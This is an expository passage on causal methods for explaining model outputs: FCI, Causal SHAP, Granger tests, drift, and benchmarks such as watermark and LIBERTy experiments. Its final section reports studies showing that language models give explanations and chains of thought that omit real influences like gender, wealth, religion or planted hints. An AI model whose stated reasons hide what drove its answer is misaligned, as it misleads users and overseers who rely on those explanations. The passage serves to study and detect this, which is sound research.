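Sani and colleagues then studied two networks trained on real photographs. The first sorted birds into nine groups, such as sparrows, and classified 86.57 per cent of 529 test images correctly. People had labelled the full dataset of 3,538 images with 312 yes-or-no characteristics. Sani and colleagues merged these characteristics into 26 attributes, because some combinations of so many labels would occur rarely or never.

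To check how much the results depended on chance, the researchers ran FCI on 50 random samples drawn from the data with replacement. FCI identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often as causes or possible causes.

They also applied two well-known explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, to the same network. Both tools highlighted areas of pixels on the bird's body but could not show whether the network responded to a wing's shape or its pattern, since these are in the same place. FCI can distinguish shape from pattern because people had labelled them separately.

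The list of bird attributes is fragile, however. FCI needs a threshold for deciding when an association is strong enough to count, and the published version uses 0.05. A 2023 draft by Sani and colleagues used 0.00001, which requires much stronger evidence to keep a link. The text of that draft names size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable attributes, although one of its captions still names the wing attributes. Both versions appear to use the same network, because its accuracy is identical to two decimal places. Both also describe their three attributes as "intuitively salient" for telling birds apart, so intuition can't be used to decide which list is right.

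The second network looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and was right for 41 of 55 test images. The dataset consisted of 120 X-rays with pneumonia and 120 in which radiologists had reported no findings. Seven labels, which software had extracted from the radiologists' reports, recorded other conditions. Over 100 random samples, the most stable causes or possible causes were

- atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue
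- effusion, or fluid around the lungs
- infiltration, or abnormally dense areas of lung.

An enlarged heart, a mass, a nodule and air around the lung were less stable. This result held up better than the one for birds. The 2023 draft named the same three conditions, although it left out one image and used a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

Sani and colleagues find the result reassuring because doctors associate all three conditions with pneumonia. But a condition can be linked to the disease without the network responding to it. Anyone who judged the skin cancer network by medical plausibility would have expected it to respond to the mole and not to the ink. Judging by plausibility can therefore miss the cases an auditor is looking for, in which a model uses something implausible.

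The way Sani and colleagues chose the X-rays is a more serious problem. If the comparison images had no findings, all seven conditions should be absent from them. Each condition would then appear only in the pneumonia group, so it would correlate with a pneumonia prediction whether or not the network used it. FCI has extra symbols for associations that arise from how cases were selected, but Sani and colleagues set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

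The sample is also small for this kind of test. Matching X-rays on six conditions divides them into 64 groups that average fewer than four images each. When a test has too little data to detect an association, FCI treats the two variables as independent and deletes the link between them. FCI could therefore leave a rare condition out of the graph even if the network relied on it.

The stability measure counts definite and possible causes together. An attribute could be a possible cause in every sample and still have no effect on the output.

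### Independence by coincidence

FCI assumes *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are independent only when the causal graph makes them so, and not because two effects happen to cancel. In the earlier payroll example, deductions and take-home pay were unrelated only because two effects cancelled exactly, which violates this assumption. FCI would find them independent and delete the link between them. It would then make gross pay a collider, which gives a causal graph with the same structure as the one for breakfast and diabetes.

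Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation is more of a problem in practice because a test on a few hundred cases often can't distinguish a weak association from none.

Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their results for real photographs, because nobody knows the true causes. They suggest using generative models to produce realistic X-rays with and without effusion and running the classifier on both. That would be a good check, but it requires access to the classifier.

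### Choosing what to record

Causal discovery can only find causes that someone has recorded. A two-headed arrow indicates that a cause is missing but doesn't identify it. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract properties from images automatically but found none suitable, because the extracted properties often did not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

*Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* applies a similar approach to a model that classifies the sentiment of Reddit comments. It combines labels from people, such as the forum where a comment appeared, with features that software can compute, such as the number of words in the comment or whether it contains words about men. It also estimates how much these features reveal about the model's behaviour, which gives an analyst some warning if the list of features is poor.

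In a method called CHIME, people first name the concepts that a model might be responding to, and the method then searches for causal relationships. It therefore doesn't depend on the labels a dataset happens to include. It would work well for a model that responds to violet ink, which is easy to see, but less well for one that responds to a faint pattern left by a particular brand of camera.

### Learning the graph for Shapley values

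Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn the causal graph for Shapley values from data instead of asking an expert for it. Their method still has to run the model on new inputs, so a log is enough for the causal graph but not for the credits. It has five steps:

1. Learn a causal graph with the *PC algorithm*, a simpler relative of FCI that assumes there are no hidden common causes.
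2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression.
3. Calculate a Shapley value for each feature, filling in unknown features according to the graph.
4. Multiply each value by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the target.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

The first step often doesn't determine the direction of some effects. The data contain the same independences whether A affects B and B affects C, C affects B and B affects A, or B affects both A and C. Ng and colleagues use IDA, a procedure that estimates the effects under each graph that fits the data, and average the estimates.

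They report that, on both artificial and real data, the method gives less credit to features that are merely correlated with the target. This result is partly built in, because step 4 gives zero credit to any feature with no causal path to the target. In their leading example, the target is lung cancer rather than a model's prediction of it, so step 4 mixes causes of the outcome into an explanation of the output.

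For example, renting a penthouse does not affect real pay, so the salary model's penthouse input gets a share of zero in step 4 if the graph is correct. Tom's degree then gets the whole +4 by which his prediction exceeds the average, even though the model would have put him above the threshold if he had rented a penthouse. Someone using these shares to check the model for irrelevant inputs would miss the penthouse.

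Step 5 can also reverse the signs of the credits, so that a feature that raised the output appears to have lowered it. Suppose two features have Shapley values of +1 and −2 after step 3, and shares of ¾ and ¼. Step 4 turns these values into +0.75 and −0.5, which add up to +0.25. The credits have to add up to −1, so step 5 multiplies both by −4 and returns −3 and +2.

### Records that arrive over time

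Many logs record a sequence of events, such as a bank's decisions from one month to the next. Dates help with causal questions because an effect can't come before its cause. The economist Clive Granger used this idea in a test that is now standard for such data. One variable *Granger-causes* another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past can do. For an input X and a model's output Ŷ, the simplest version fits the equation

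Ŷₜ = a + b Ŷₜ₋₁ + c Xₜ₋₁ + error

and tests whether c differs from zero.

When the model has no memory, the test can give both false positives and false negatives. Suppose an electricity company's model predicts demand from today's temperature alone. A fall in air pressure yesterday often means a colder day today, so yesterday's pressure helps predict the model's output, and c is not zero. But changing the barometer reading would not change the output.

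Suppose a bank's fraud model uses only the amount of the current purchase, and the sizes of each customer's purchases are unrelated. The amount of the last purchase then doesn't help predict the current score, so c is zero, even though the score depends entirely on the current amount.

For a model without memory, the analyst should compare outputs with the inputs the model received at the same moment, as in the weighted salary calculation. Granger-type tests are better suited to models with memory, such as an agent that remembers what it saw earlier in a maze. Even then, a hidden cause that affects the input before the output can produce a false result.

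### Drift

The pattern of data in a log may change over time, which researchers call *drift*. Drift can change explanations even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example with f = X1, conditional attribution gave X2 0.20 credit for the record (1, 1) when the two features agreed in 90 per cent of records. If they later agree in 70 per cent, the credit falls to 0.10.

Interventional attribution avoids this problem but still depends on the average output. Changing X1 from 0 to 1 always raises the output by exactly 1, but the credit X1 gets for equalling 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.20 when the share of records with that value rises from 50 to 80 per cent. An analyst who monitors a model through its attributions could therefore raise an alarm when the model has not changed.

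The model may change too, usually because its developers have retrained it. Suppose a lender replaces its model halfway through the year. The old model approves 80 per cent of applicants and the new one 40 per cent, and neither uses the method of application as an input. Over the same period, the share of applications made by telephone rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

| | By telephone | Online |
|---|---|---|
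| Approved by the old model | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Approved by the new model | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Approved overall | 48% | 72% |

In the log for the whole year, applying by telephone appears to lower the approval rate by 24 percentage points. The model version confounds this estimate, and an auditor can remove its influence only if the lender recorded which version made each decision.

Drift can also help the analyst. Two features that always matched in last year's log might differ in some of this year's records, and those records could show which feature the model uses.

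### When outputs become inputs

All the methods for logs described above rely on a model's output not affecting its inputs. This holds for a single photograph, but a lender's decision can change what the lender sees the next time the same person applies.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, in thousands of pounds, and approves scores of 20 or more. Two applicants each earn £30,000. Anna owes £5,000, so she scores 20 and is approved. Beth owes £5,100, so she scores 19.8 and is refused. Beth borrows the same amount as Anna from another company, which charges her £1,000 in fees. A year later, both have repaid the new loans, but Beth has not paid the fees. Anna still owes £5,000, while Beth now owes £6,100, which lowers her score to 17.8.

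The extra £100 of debt lowered Beth's first score by 0.2, and querying the model would reveal only this effect. The debt also led the lender to refuse her, and the refusal increased the gap to 2.2. An explanation of the second decision that mentions only her debt is correct about the model, but it omits that the lender helped create that debt.

Feedback from a model's outputs to its recorded inputs can cause errors in causal discovery if the log has no dates. Suppose an auditor obtains people's credit records some time after a lender's decisions, and some of the debt in those records resulted from being refused a loan. If the auditor runs FCI with the constraint that outputs never cause inputs, the algorithm has to account for the association between debt and refusal in some other way. It could mark debt as a possible cause of refusal even if the model does not use debt.

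If the records are dated, the auditor can treat each year's values as separate variables. Debt in the first year affects the first decision, which affects debt in the second year, which affects the second decision. The loop becomes a chain, and FCI can use the order of events as background knowledge.

The lender's threshold also lets researchers estimate the effect of a refusal without an experiment. Applicants who score 19.8 and 20 are nearly identical, but only one group gets a loan. If many applicants fall just above and just below the threshold, the difference between the two groups' debts a year later is a reasonable estimate of how much the decision changed those debts. The estimate applies to people near the threshold, and it fails if applicants know the formula well enough to raise their scores just over it.

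## Tests in which the true causes are known

Nobody knows the true causes of a real X-ray classifier's outputs, so researchers also test explanation methods on cases they build themselves. They generate data from a causal graph, or add a feature such as a watermark to photographs, and compare each explanation with effects they built in or can measure.

### Causes of the output or of the outcome

If researchers scored explanations of the salary model against the causes of real salaries, they would penalize a method that correctly reported the model's use of penthouses. A method that copied the causal graph without examining the model would score higher, and so would Ng and colleagues' Causal SHAP, which gives penthouses no credit.

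To test explanations of a model's output, researchers have to establish what affects it. They can sometimes read this from the model, as Sani and colleagues did with the formula in their shape simulation. Otherwise, they can change one thing and rerun the model.

### Random causal graphs

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, tested attributions on random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. They calculated each feature from its causes with one of three kinds of formula (a weighted sum, an S-shaped curve, or a formula in which two causes interact) and added random noise. The target was a weighted sum of a randomly chosen fifth of the features, plus noise, and they trained a Lasso model to predict it.

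They defined the true effect of feature i as

E[f(X) | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), R] − E[f(X) | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), R]

where bᵢ is a baseline value and R stands for the values of the other *root features*, which have no causes in the graph. This is an effect on the model's output, but, as with causal Shapley values, the intervention changes the real feature.

The score was the rank correlation between the attributions and the true effects, which is 1 if the two orders of the features match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Michiels and colleagues plot the scores and describe them in words. For root features, their own method, *causal integrated gradients*, had a nearly perfect correlation, and causal Shapley values came close behind. Conditional attribution and ordinary integrated gradients, which uses no causal graph, fell "considerably short". Causal integrated gradients also did best when all the features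 were included.

*Integrated gradients* moves from a baseline to the actual case in small steps. At each step it multiplies the change in each feature by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, and it adds up the results. The causal version first predicts each feature from its causes. It then attributes the part of the change that the causes account for to those causes, and only the remainder to the feature itself.

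The following example, which Michiels and colleagues describe without numbers, shows what the benchmark rewards. Suppose the model is f = X1 + X2, where X1 completely determines X2 and the two are always equal. Both average 0, and we want to explain the output when both equal 1.

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, as the benchmark defines it | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
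| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |

Both causal methods put the features in the right order, and the other two produce a tie. But integrated gradients correctly describes how the model uses the two entries, since the model adds them with equal weight. It scores badly because the benchmark measures what would happen if someone changed the real X1. The zero for X2 is also wrong by the benchmark's definition, which gives X2 an effect of 1, but a rank correlation measures only the order.

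Michiels and colleagues say that their method is not meant for finding faults in a particular model. The method also needs the model's slopes, in addition to its inputs and outputs. An analyst could estimate the slopes by changing each feature slightly and querying the model. With 1,000 features and the 100 steps used in the benchmark, this would take about 100,000 queries per explanation.

### A chain of three variables

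*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* uses a test small enough to check by hand. X causes M and M causes Y. X has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, M is X plus noise, and Y is M plus noise, where each noise term has a variance of 0.1. The best model for predicting each variable from the other two is:

- for Y, f = M
- for M, f = 0.5X + 0.5Y
- for X, f = 0.5 + (5/7)(M − 0.5).

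When all three variables equal 1, the features get the credits below. The paper compares the first two methods, and the interventional credits follow from that method's definition.

| Target | Feature | Conditional attribution | Causal Shapley values | Interventional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Y | M | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| M | X | 0.31 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| M | Y | 0.19 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
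| X | M | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| X | Y | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional and causal credits agree when the target is Y, because observing X and setting X both raise the expected value of M to 1. They differ when the inputs include an effect. In the model that predicts X, observing that Y = 1 raises the expected value of M from 0.5 to 0.89, and the expected output from 0.5 to 0.78. Y comes first in half of the orders, so conditional attribution gives it half of the rise in expected output, or 0.14. Setting Y to 1 does not change M, because the arrow runs from M to Y, so the causal credit for Y is 0 and M gets the whole 0.36.

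The paper judges the methods by seven criteria. Conditional attribution meets three of them, causal Shapley values meet four, and the paper's own method, *probabilistic causal impact*, meets all seven. Under three of the criteria, a feature that does not cause the target should get no credit. Causal Shapley values fail two of these by crediting Y in the model that predicts M and M in the model that predicts X. Both models use these features, however, so the credits are correct about the outputs and wrong only about the outcomes. Probabilistic causal impact avoids these errors by calculating how the outcome itself would change, which requires a full causal model of the world.

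Another criterion requires M to get more credit than X for Y, because M affects Y directly. The paper calls this a convention and says the opposite order would be "equally principled". Causal integrated gradients, the method that did best on the random graphs, would fail this criterion even though both tests have the correct causes. It would give X 0.5 and M nothing, because X accounts for all of M's value here.

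### Watermarks and lightness

Researchers who explain image classifiers often cite a case in which the explanation method layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was more common on these than on pictures of cars, so people concluded that the method had revealed a shortcut the model had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs.

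They made three versions of the collection. In the first, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, they put it on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained neural networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The results below show how often a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

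| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| On half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 85% | 87% | 90% |

The drop from 92 to 79 per cent in the first row confirms that those networks had learned to use the watermark. If attributions reveal such shortcuts, they should assign much more credit to the watermark in these networks than in those in the second row.

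Clark and colleagues compared five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each test photograph, they divided the average credit in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for photographs with a watermark and about 1 for those without, whichever collection the network had learned from. All five methods use a network's gradients or internal calculations, so these results do not directly test methods that only query a model.

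The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, highlighted similar areas.

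Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. Two methods still gave the watermark's area extra credit, but two others now gave it less credit when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients also gave it less, except in networks trained without watermarks. This is probably because some methods measure each pixel from a starting value of 0, and bright pixels have values near 0 under the reversed coding, so they get little credit.

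A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version scored 97 per cent on similar photographs but only 64 per cent when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods rated lightness as more important in brighter test photographs and less important in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to rely on it.

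Clark and colleagues conclude that credit depends mainly on *salience*, or visual prominence, such as brightness and sharp edges. But they judge credit by whether a feature carries information about the class, and a feature can affect the output without doing so. A network trained with watermarks on half the photographs in each class may use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies underneath, much as the glucose model subtracted breakfast. Those pixels would then deserve credit because they affect the output. Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on photographs that had them, so the watermark probably affected their outputs too.

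The experiments show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut, since these methods highlight the watermark almost as strongly when there is no shortcut to learn. They do not prove that the credits misstate what affects the output. Comparing the network's outputs on the two versions of each photograph would test that more directly.

### Changing a concept in a text

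For text, researchers have used the benchmark *CEBaB* (2022), built from restaurant reviews, to measure the effect of changing a whole concept. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), people edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable to produce a collection of 15,089 texts. Each edit targeted one of four concepts, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) lists as food, service, ambience and noise. One edit changed the food from "average" to "above average" but left the service terrible.

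Researchers measure the effect of an edit as the difference between the model's outputs on the original and edited reviews, and they score an explanation by how close its estimate comes to that difference. Many popular methods did no better than a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired concepts and compares the model's output on it with the output on the original.

Human edits are only approximate interventions. One editor who had to mention noise turned "a HOTEL restaurant" into "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the hotel. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tried to avoid this problem by controlling how the texts were written in the first place. They built three collections: interviews with nurses at risk of workplace violence, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements. They made each pair of texts in four steps:

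1. Draw the values of at least eight concepts from a causal graph. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience.
2. Choose a fictional author and an outline adapted from real texts, and have the language model GPT-4o write a text that fits them and the concepts.
3. Change one concept and recalculate every concept that depends on it, keeping the random influences from step 1 the same.
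4. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author and outline. Its settings remove randomness, so any difference between the texts comes from the change in step 3.

Toker and colleagues used about 3,250 such pairs to test explanations of five models. They measured the error between the estimated and true effects, where 0 is perfect. They also measured how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5.

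| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.44 and 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity (two versions) | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal calculations (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

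Matching finds the most similar existing text in which the concept has the new value and compares the model's outputs on the two texts. It needs a log of texts and outputs but no new queries. Even the best version got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It did much better on DeBERTa, a small network trained for the same task (error 0.16, order score 0.88), than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). For GPT-4o's assessments of job applicants, it wrongly listed age instead of race among the three most influential concepts.

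Earlier work on *CEBaB* found the opposite ranking, with edits by language models ahead of matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because *CEBaB* rewards imitating human editors, which language models do well. But *LIBERTy* may similarly favour matching, because the candidate texts come from the same process as the correct answers. An editing model has to change an existing text without knowing the graph's formulas or the random influences on each concept.

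In *LIBERTy*, the correct answer for an explanation is the change in the model's output, but the graph also gives the true change in the outcome. The table shows both changes for the interviews with nurses, measured as the total change in the probabilities of the possible answers.

| Concept changed | Change in the outcome | Change in GPT-4o's output |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.15 | 0.30 |
| Gender | 1.27 | 0.59 |
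| Race | 0.48 | 0.72 |

An explanation that gave race more weight than age would describe GPT-4o correctly, even though race does not affect violence more than age does in this simulated workplace. Toker and colleagues suggest that deliberate training makes GPT-4o respond weakly to demographic concepts, although race is an exception here.

### What built-in causes leave out

A method that fails on a simple artificial case is unlikely to do better on a harder one, but success on a simple case is weaker evidence of how it would do on harder ones. The random graphs were at most two levels deep, and a linear model predicted a target that was a weighted sum. *LIBERTy* has longer causal chains, but Toker and colleagues say they did not intend their graphs to match the world. GPT-4o wrote all the texts and was also one of the models they explained, so the tests do not show how well the methods would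 work on applications that people wrote.

Test designers may also give some methods more help than others. On the random graphs, Michiels and colleagues gave the causal methods the exact formulas that had generated the features. Conditional attribution had to assume that the features followed a normal distribution, which the curved and interacting formulas do not produce. To save time on graphs with 464 or more features, they sampled 4 orders instead of 10 for causal Shapley values. Their own method did almost as well when it estimated the formulas from data.

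Having the correct graph mattered more. In a simulation of more than 2,000 genes, Michiels and colleagues measured how well the method ranked the genes that drive cell development, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. It scored 98 with the correct graph. Adding false arrows among the driving genes never lowered the score below 93, but reversing a quarter of the true ones lowered it to 79, and reversing three quarters to 51. Analysts working with real data seldom know how many of their arrows are reversed.

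*Causal Integrated Gradients* and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* each introduce a method that came first in tests its inventors designed. The *LIBERTy* result is more reassuring in this respect, because an existing method beat the one that Toker and colleagues introduced.

A method's inventors can favour it through their choice of what counts as a correct answer, without manipulating any data. Michiels and colleagues also studied real blood cells, some exposed to interferon, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. They trained a network to recognise the exposed cells and ranked genes by how much their credit differed between exposed and unexposed cells. Causal integrated gradients was the best at finding the genes that regulate the response. But when the correct answers were the genes whose activity measurably changed, 94 to 100 per cent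 of the top ten from ordinary integrated gradients were correct, depending on cell type, compared with 34 to 52 per cent for the causal version. Michiels and colleagues report both results and explain that the regulators' own activity seldom changes much.

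## Experiments on the reasons language models give

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to compare two applicants for a nursing job. The applicants were an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited the applicants' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender.

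The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. If gender had made no difference, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. One explanation cited her age in her favour, as a sign of experience. Again, none of the explanations mentioned gender.

A language model can state its reasons in ordinary sentences, which an attribution or a causal graph cannot do. It may write them before its answer, as a *chain of thought*, or afterwards, as a *post-hoc explanation*. Either kind can be convincing and still be wrong, because the model has learned from text in which people explain their own decisions. Researchers call a stated reason *plausible* if it makes sense to people and *faithful* if it matches what really led to the answer. (This has nothing to do with the faithfulness assumption in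 causal discovery.)

### Changing one thing and checking the reasons

Analysts can test the reasons a language model gives without examining its internals. They change one detail in the question, measure how the answers shift, and check whether the explanations mention that detail. Suppose a language model advises a lender, and an application gives the applicant's income, the purpose of the loan and her home town. The model recommends approving the original application in 70 of 100 runs. We then change one item at a time and run each new version 100 times. These numbers are invented.

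| Item changed | Approvals out of 100 | Explanations that cite the item |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from £30,000 to £20,000 | 30 | 95% |
| Purpose, from a car to a holiday | 65 | 60% |
| Town, from a rich one to a poor one | 45 | 0% |

Income and the town both affect the decision, but the explanations cite income and never mention the town. Most explanations cite the purpose, though it may have no effect, since two sets of 100 runs of the same application would often differ by five approvals.

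Language models usually involve some randomness, so a single changed answer proves little and the repeated runs are necessary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both the answer and the explanation can change when the same model receives the same question twice.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that models' explanations can hide the influence of social bias. One of their tasks, which Matton and colleagues describe and reuse, asks a model to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, so that a model could cite it to justify a choice that really depended on a stereotype. They found that models did this.

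### Measuring the effect of a concept

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. They call each piece of information in a question a *concept*, such as the applicants' ages or a patient's symptoms. The effect of a concept C on the answer to a question is

effect(C) = average over c′ of Σ p′(y) ln [ p′(y) / p(y) ]

Here c′ is an alternative value of the concept, p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the change makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For the town in the loan example it is

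0.45 ln(0.45/0.70) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.30) ≈ 0.13

The same calculation gives 0.34 for income and 0.01 for purpose.

Matton and colleagues compare these effects with how often the explanations of the original and changed questions present each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and frequency, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The loan model would score 0.48. It would score 0.96 if its explanations cited the town 60 per cent of the time and never cited the purpose.

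They used GPT-4o to list the concepts and write the changed questions, and collected 50 answers to each question. They assumed that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset, which let them pool results across questions. On 30 of Turpin's ambiguous questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this ranking means little.

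The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined".

| | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

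GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model refuse to judge people when their social identity is mentioned. Declining to call either man incompetent is sensible, but the model's stated reason is misleading.

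Explanations of medical answers also omitted influential factors. In a question about the long-term care of a 19-year-old with an apparent eating disorder, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

Changing one concept at a time can miss a cause when two concepts carry the same information. If the patient in a question is a retired grandmother, removing "retired" may not change the model's answer, because "grandmother" still suggests her age. The test would then count a truthful reference to her retirement as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts and suggest changing several together.

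### Letting a second model write the questions

People can swap two genders in a question by hand, but editing thousands of questions requires a faster method. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a second language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed.

The instructions to the second model depend on a causal graph. Suppose we want to know how an applicant's education affects a hiring model's output. Age affects both education and work experience, so it is a confounder, and the second model should keep it the same. Education also affects experience, because a different degree leads to different jobs. If we want the total effect of education, the second model should let experience change too. If we want only the direct effect, it should keep experience the same.

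Gat and colleagues argue that an explanation method should at least be *order-faithful*, meaning it ranks one concept above another only if the first actually has the larger effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals, which are rewritten texts, meet this condition, whereas methods that use only observed data can fail it when there is a hidden confounder. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rewritten texts.

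The main danger is that the second model changes more than it should. Suppose we ask it to replace the applicant's town, and it also changes "I own my flat" to "I rent a flat". Approvals fall from 70 to 45, but we can't tell whether the town or the renting was responsible. If renting caused the drop, and the model correctly cites it in its explanations, we will wrongly conclude that the model is hiding the influence of the town. An extra change in the applicant's favour could instead cancel out a real effect of the town.

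A rewrite can also produce an unrealistic case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Matton and colleagues' procedure to breast cancer records and found that it produced patients with medically inconsistent details.

Small edits are safer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, many of them to real users' requests, and tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model was asked to explain code that picks a random number. The code named its two settings "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the settings "a" and "b", which leaves the code's behaviour unchanged, Gemma made the error in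 only 1 of 30 runs.

Karvonen and colleagues use another language model to discard edits that change several things at once. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, but such filters are imperfect. In one example they published, an applicant named Miguel Garcia belongs to a Hindu community, a combination they describe as unlikely. Some of their gender edits changed the name "Neil" to "Neila", which is also a much rarer name.

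### Searching for causes that nobody suspected

Testing stated reasons usually requires an analyst to guess what a model might leave out. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the guessing as well as the rewriting. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it.
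3. The model under test decides on each version once.
4. If decisions flip in one direction significantly more often than in the other, the attribute has an effect. If no more than 30 per cent of the explanations for flipped decisions cite it as a reason, the method reports it as an unstated influence.

One study tested seven language models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its search for factors that influenced these decisions found known ones, such as gender and race, and new ones, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

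One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, but didn't mention religion in either explanation. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the first application and as outweighed by other strengths when approving the second.

The model decided only once on each version, so this pair could have flipped by chance. The totals are better evidence because chance flips should roughly cancel out, but over 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. Its explanations cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases that flipped.

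### Hints

Researchers can test the reasons a language model gives by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint affected its answer, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran such a study on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported that the models did not always mention the hints that changed their answers.

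In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the hint test on three small models and got results similar to those of Anthropic and other earlier studies. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought left it out, for every model, dataset and type of hint. Hints hidden in the question's formatting almost never appeared in the chains of thought.

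Zaman and Srivastava dispute this interpretation, arguing that a chain of thought is a short summary of a very large calculation, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. To test this, they generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints in the formatting, generating more chains hardly increased the chance of a mention.

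Even with the 90 per cent figure, a person who reads only one explanation may be unlikely to learn about the hint. If each chain of thought had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 90 per cent of the time.

They also replaced chains of thought with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers whose chains of thought had omitted the hint. The text of the reasoning therefore affected some answers, but a text can affect an answer and still omit other influences on it. For example, a chain of thought that gives other grounds for the professor's answer would pass this test and still mislead its reader.

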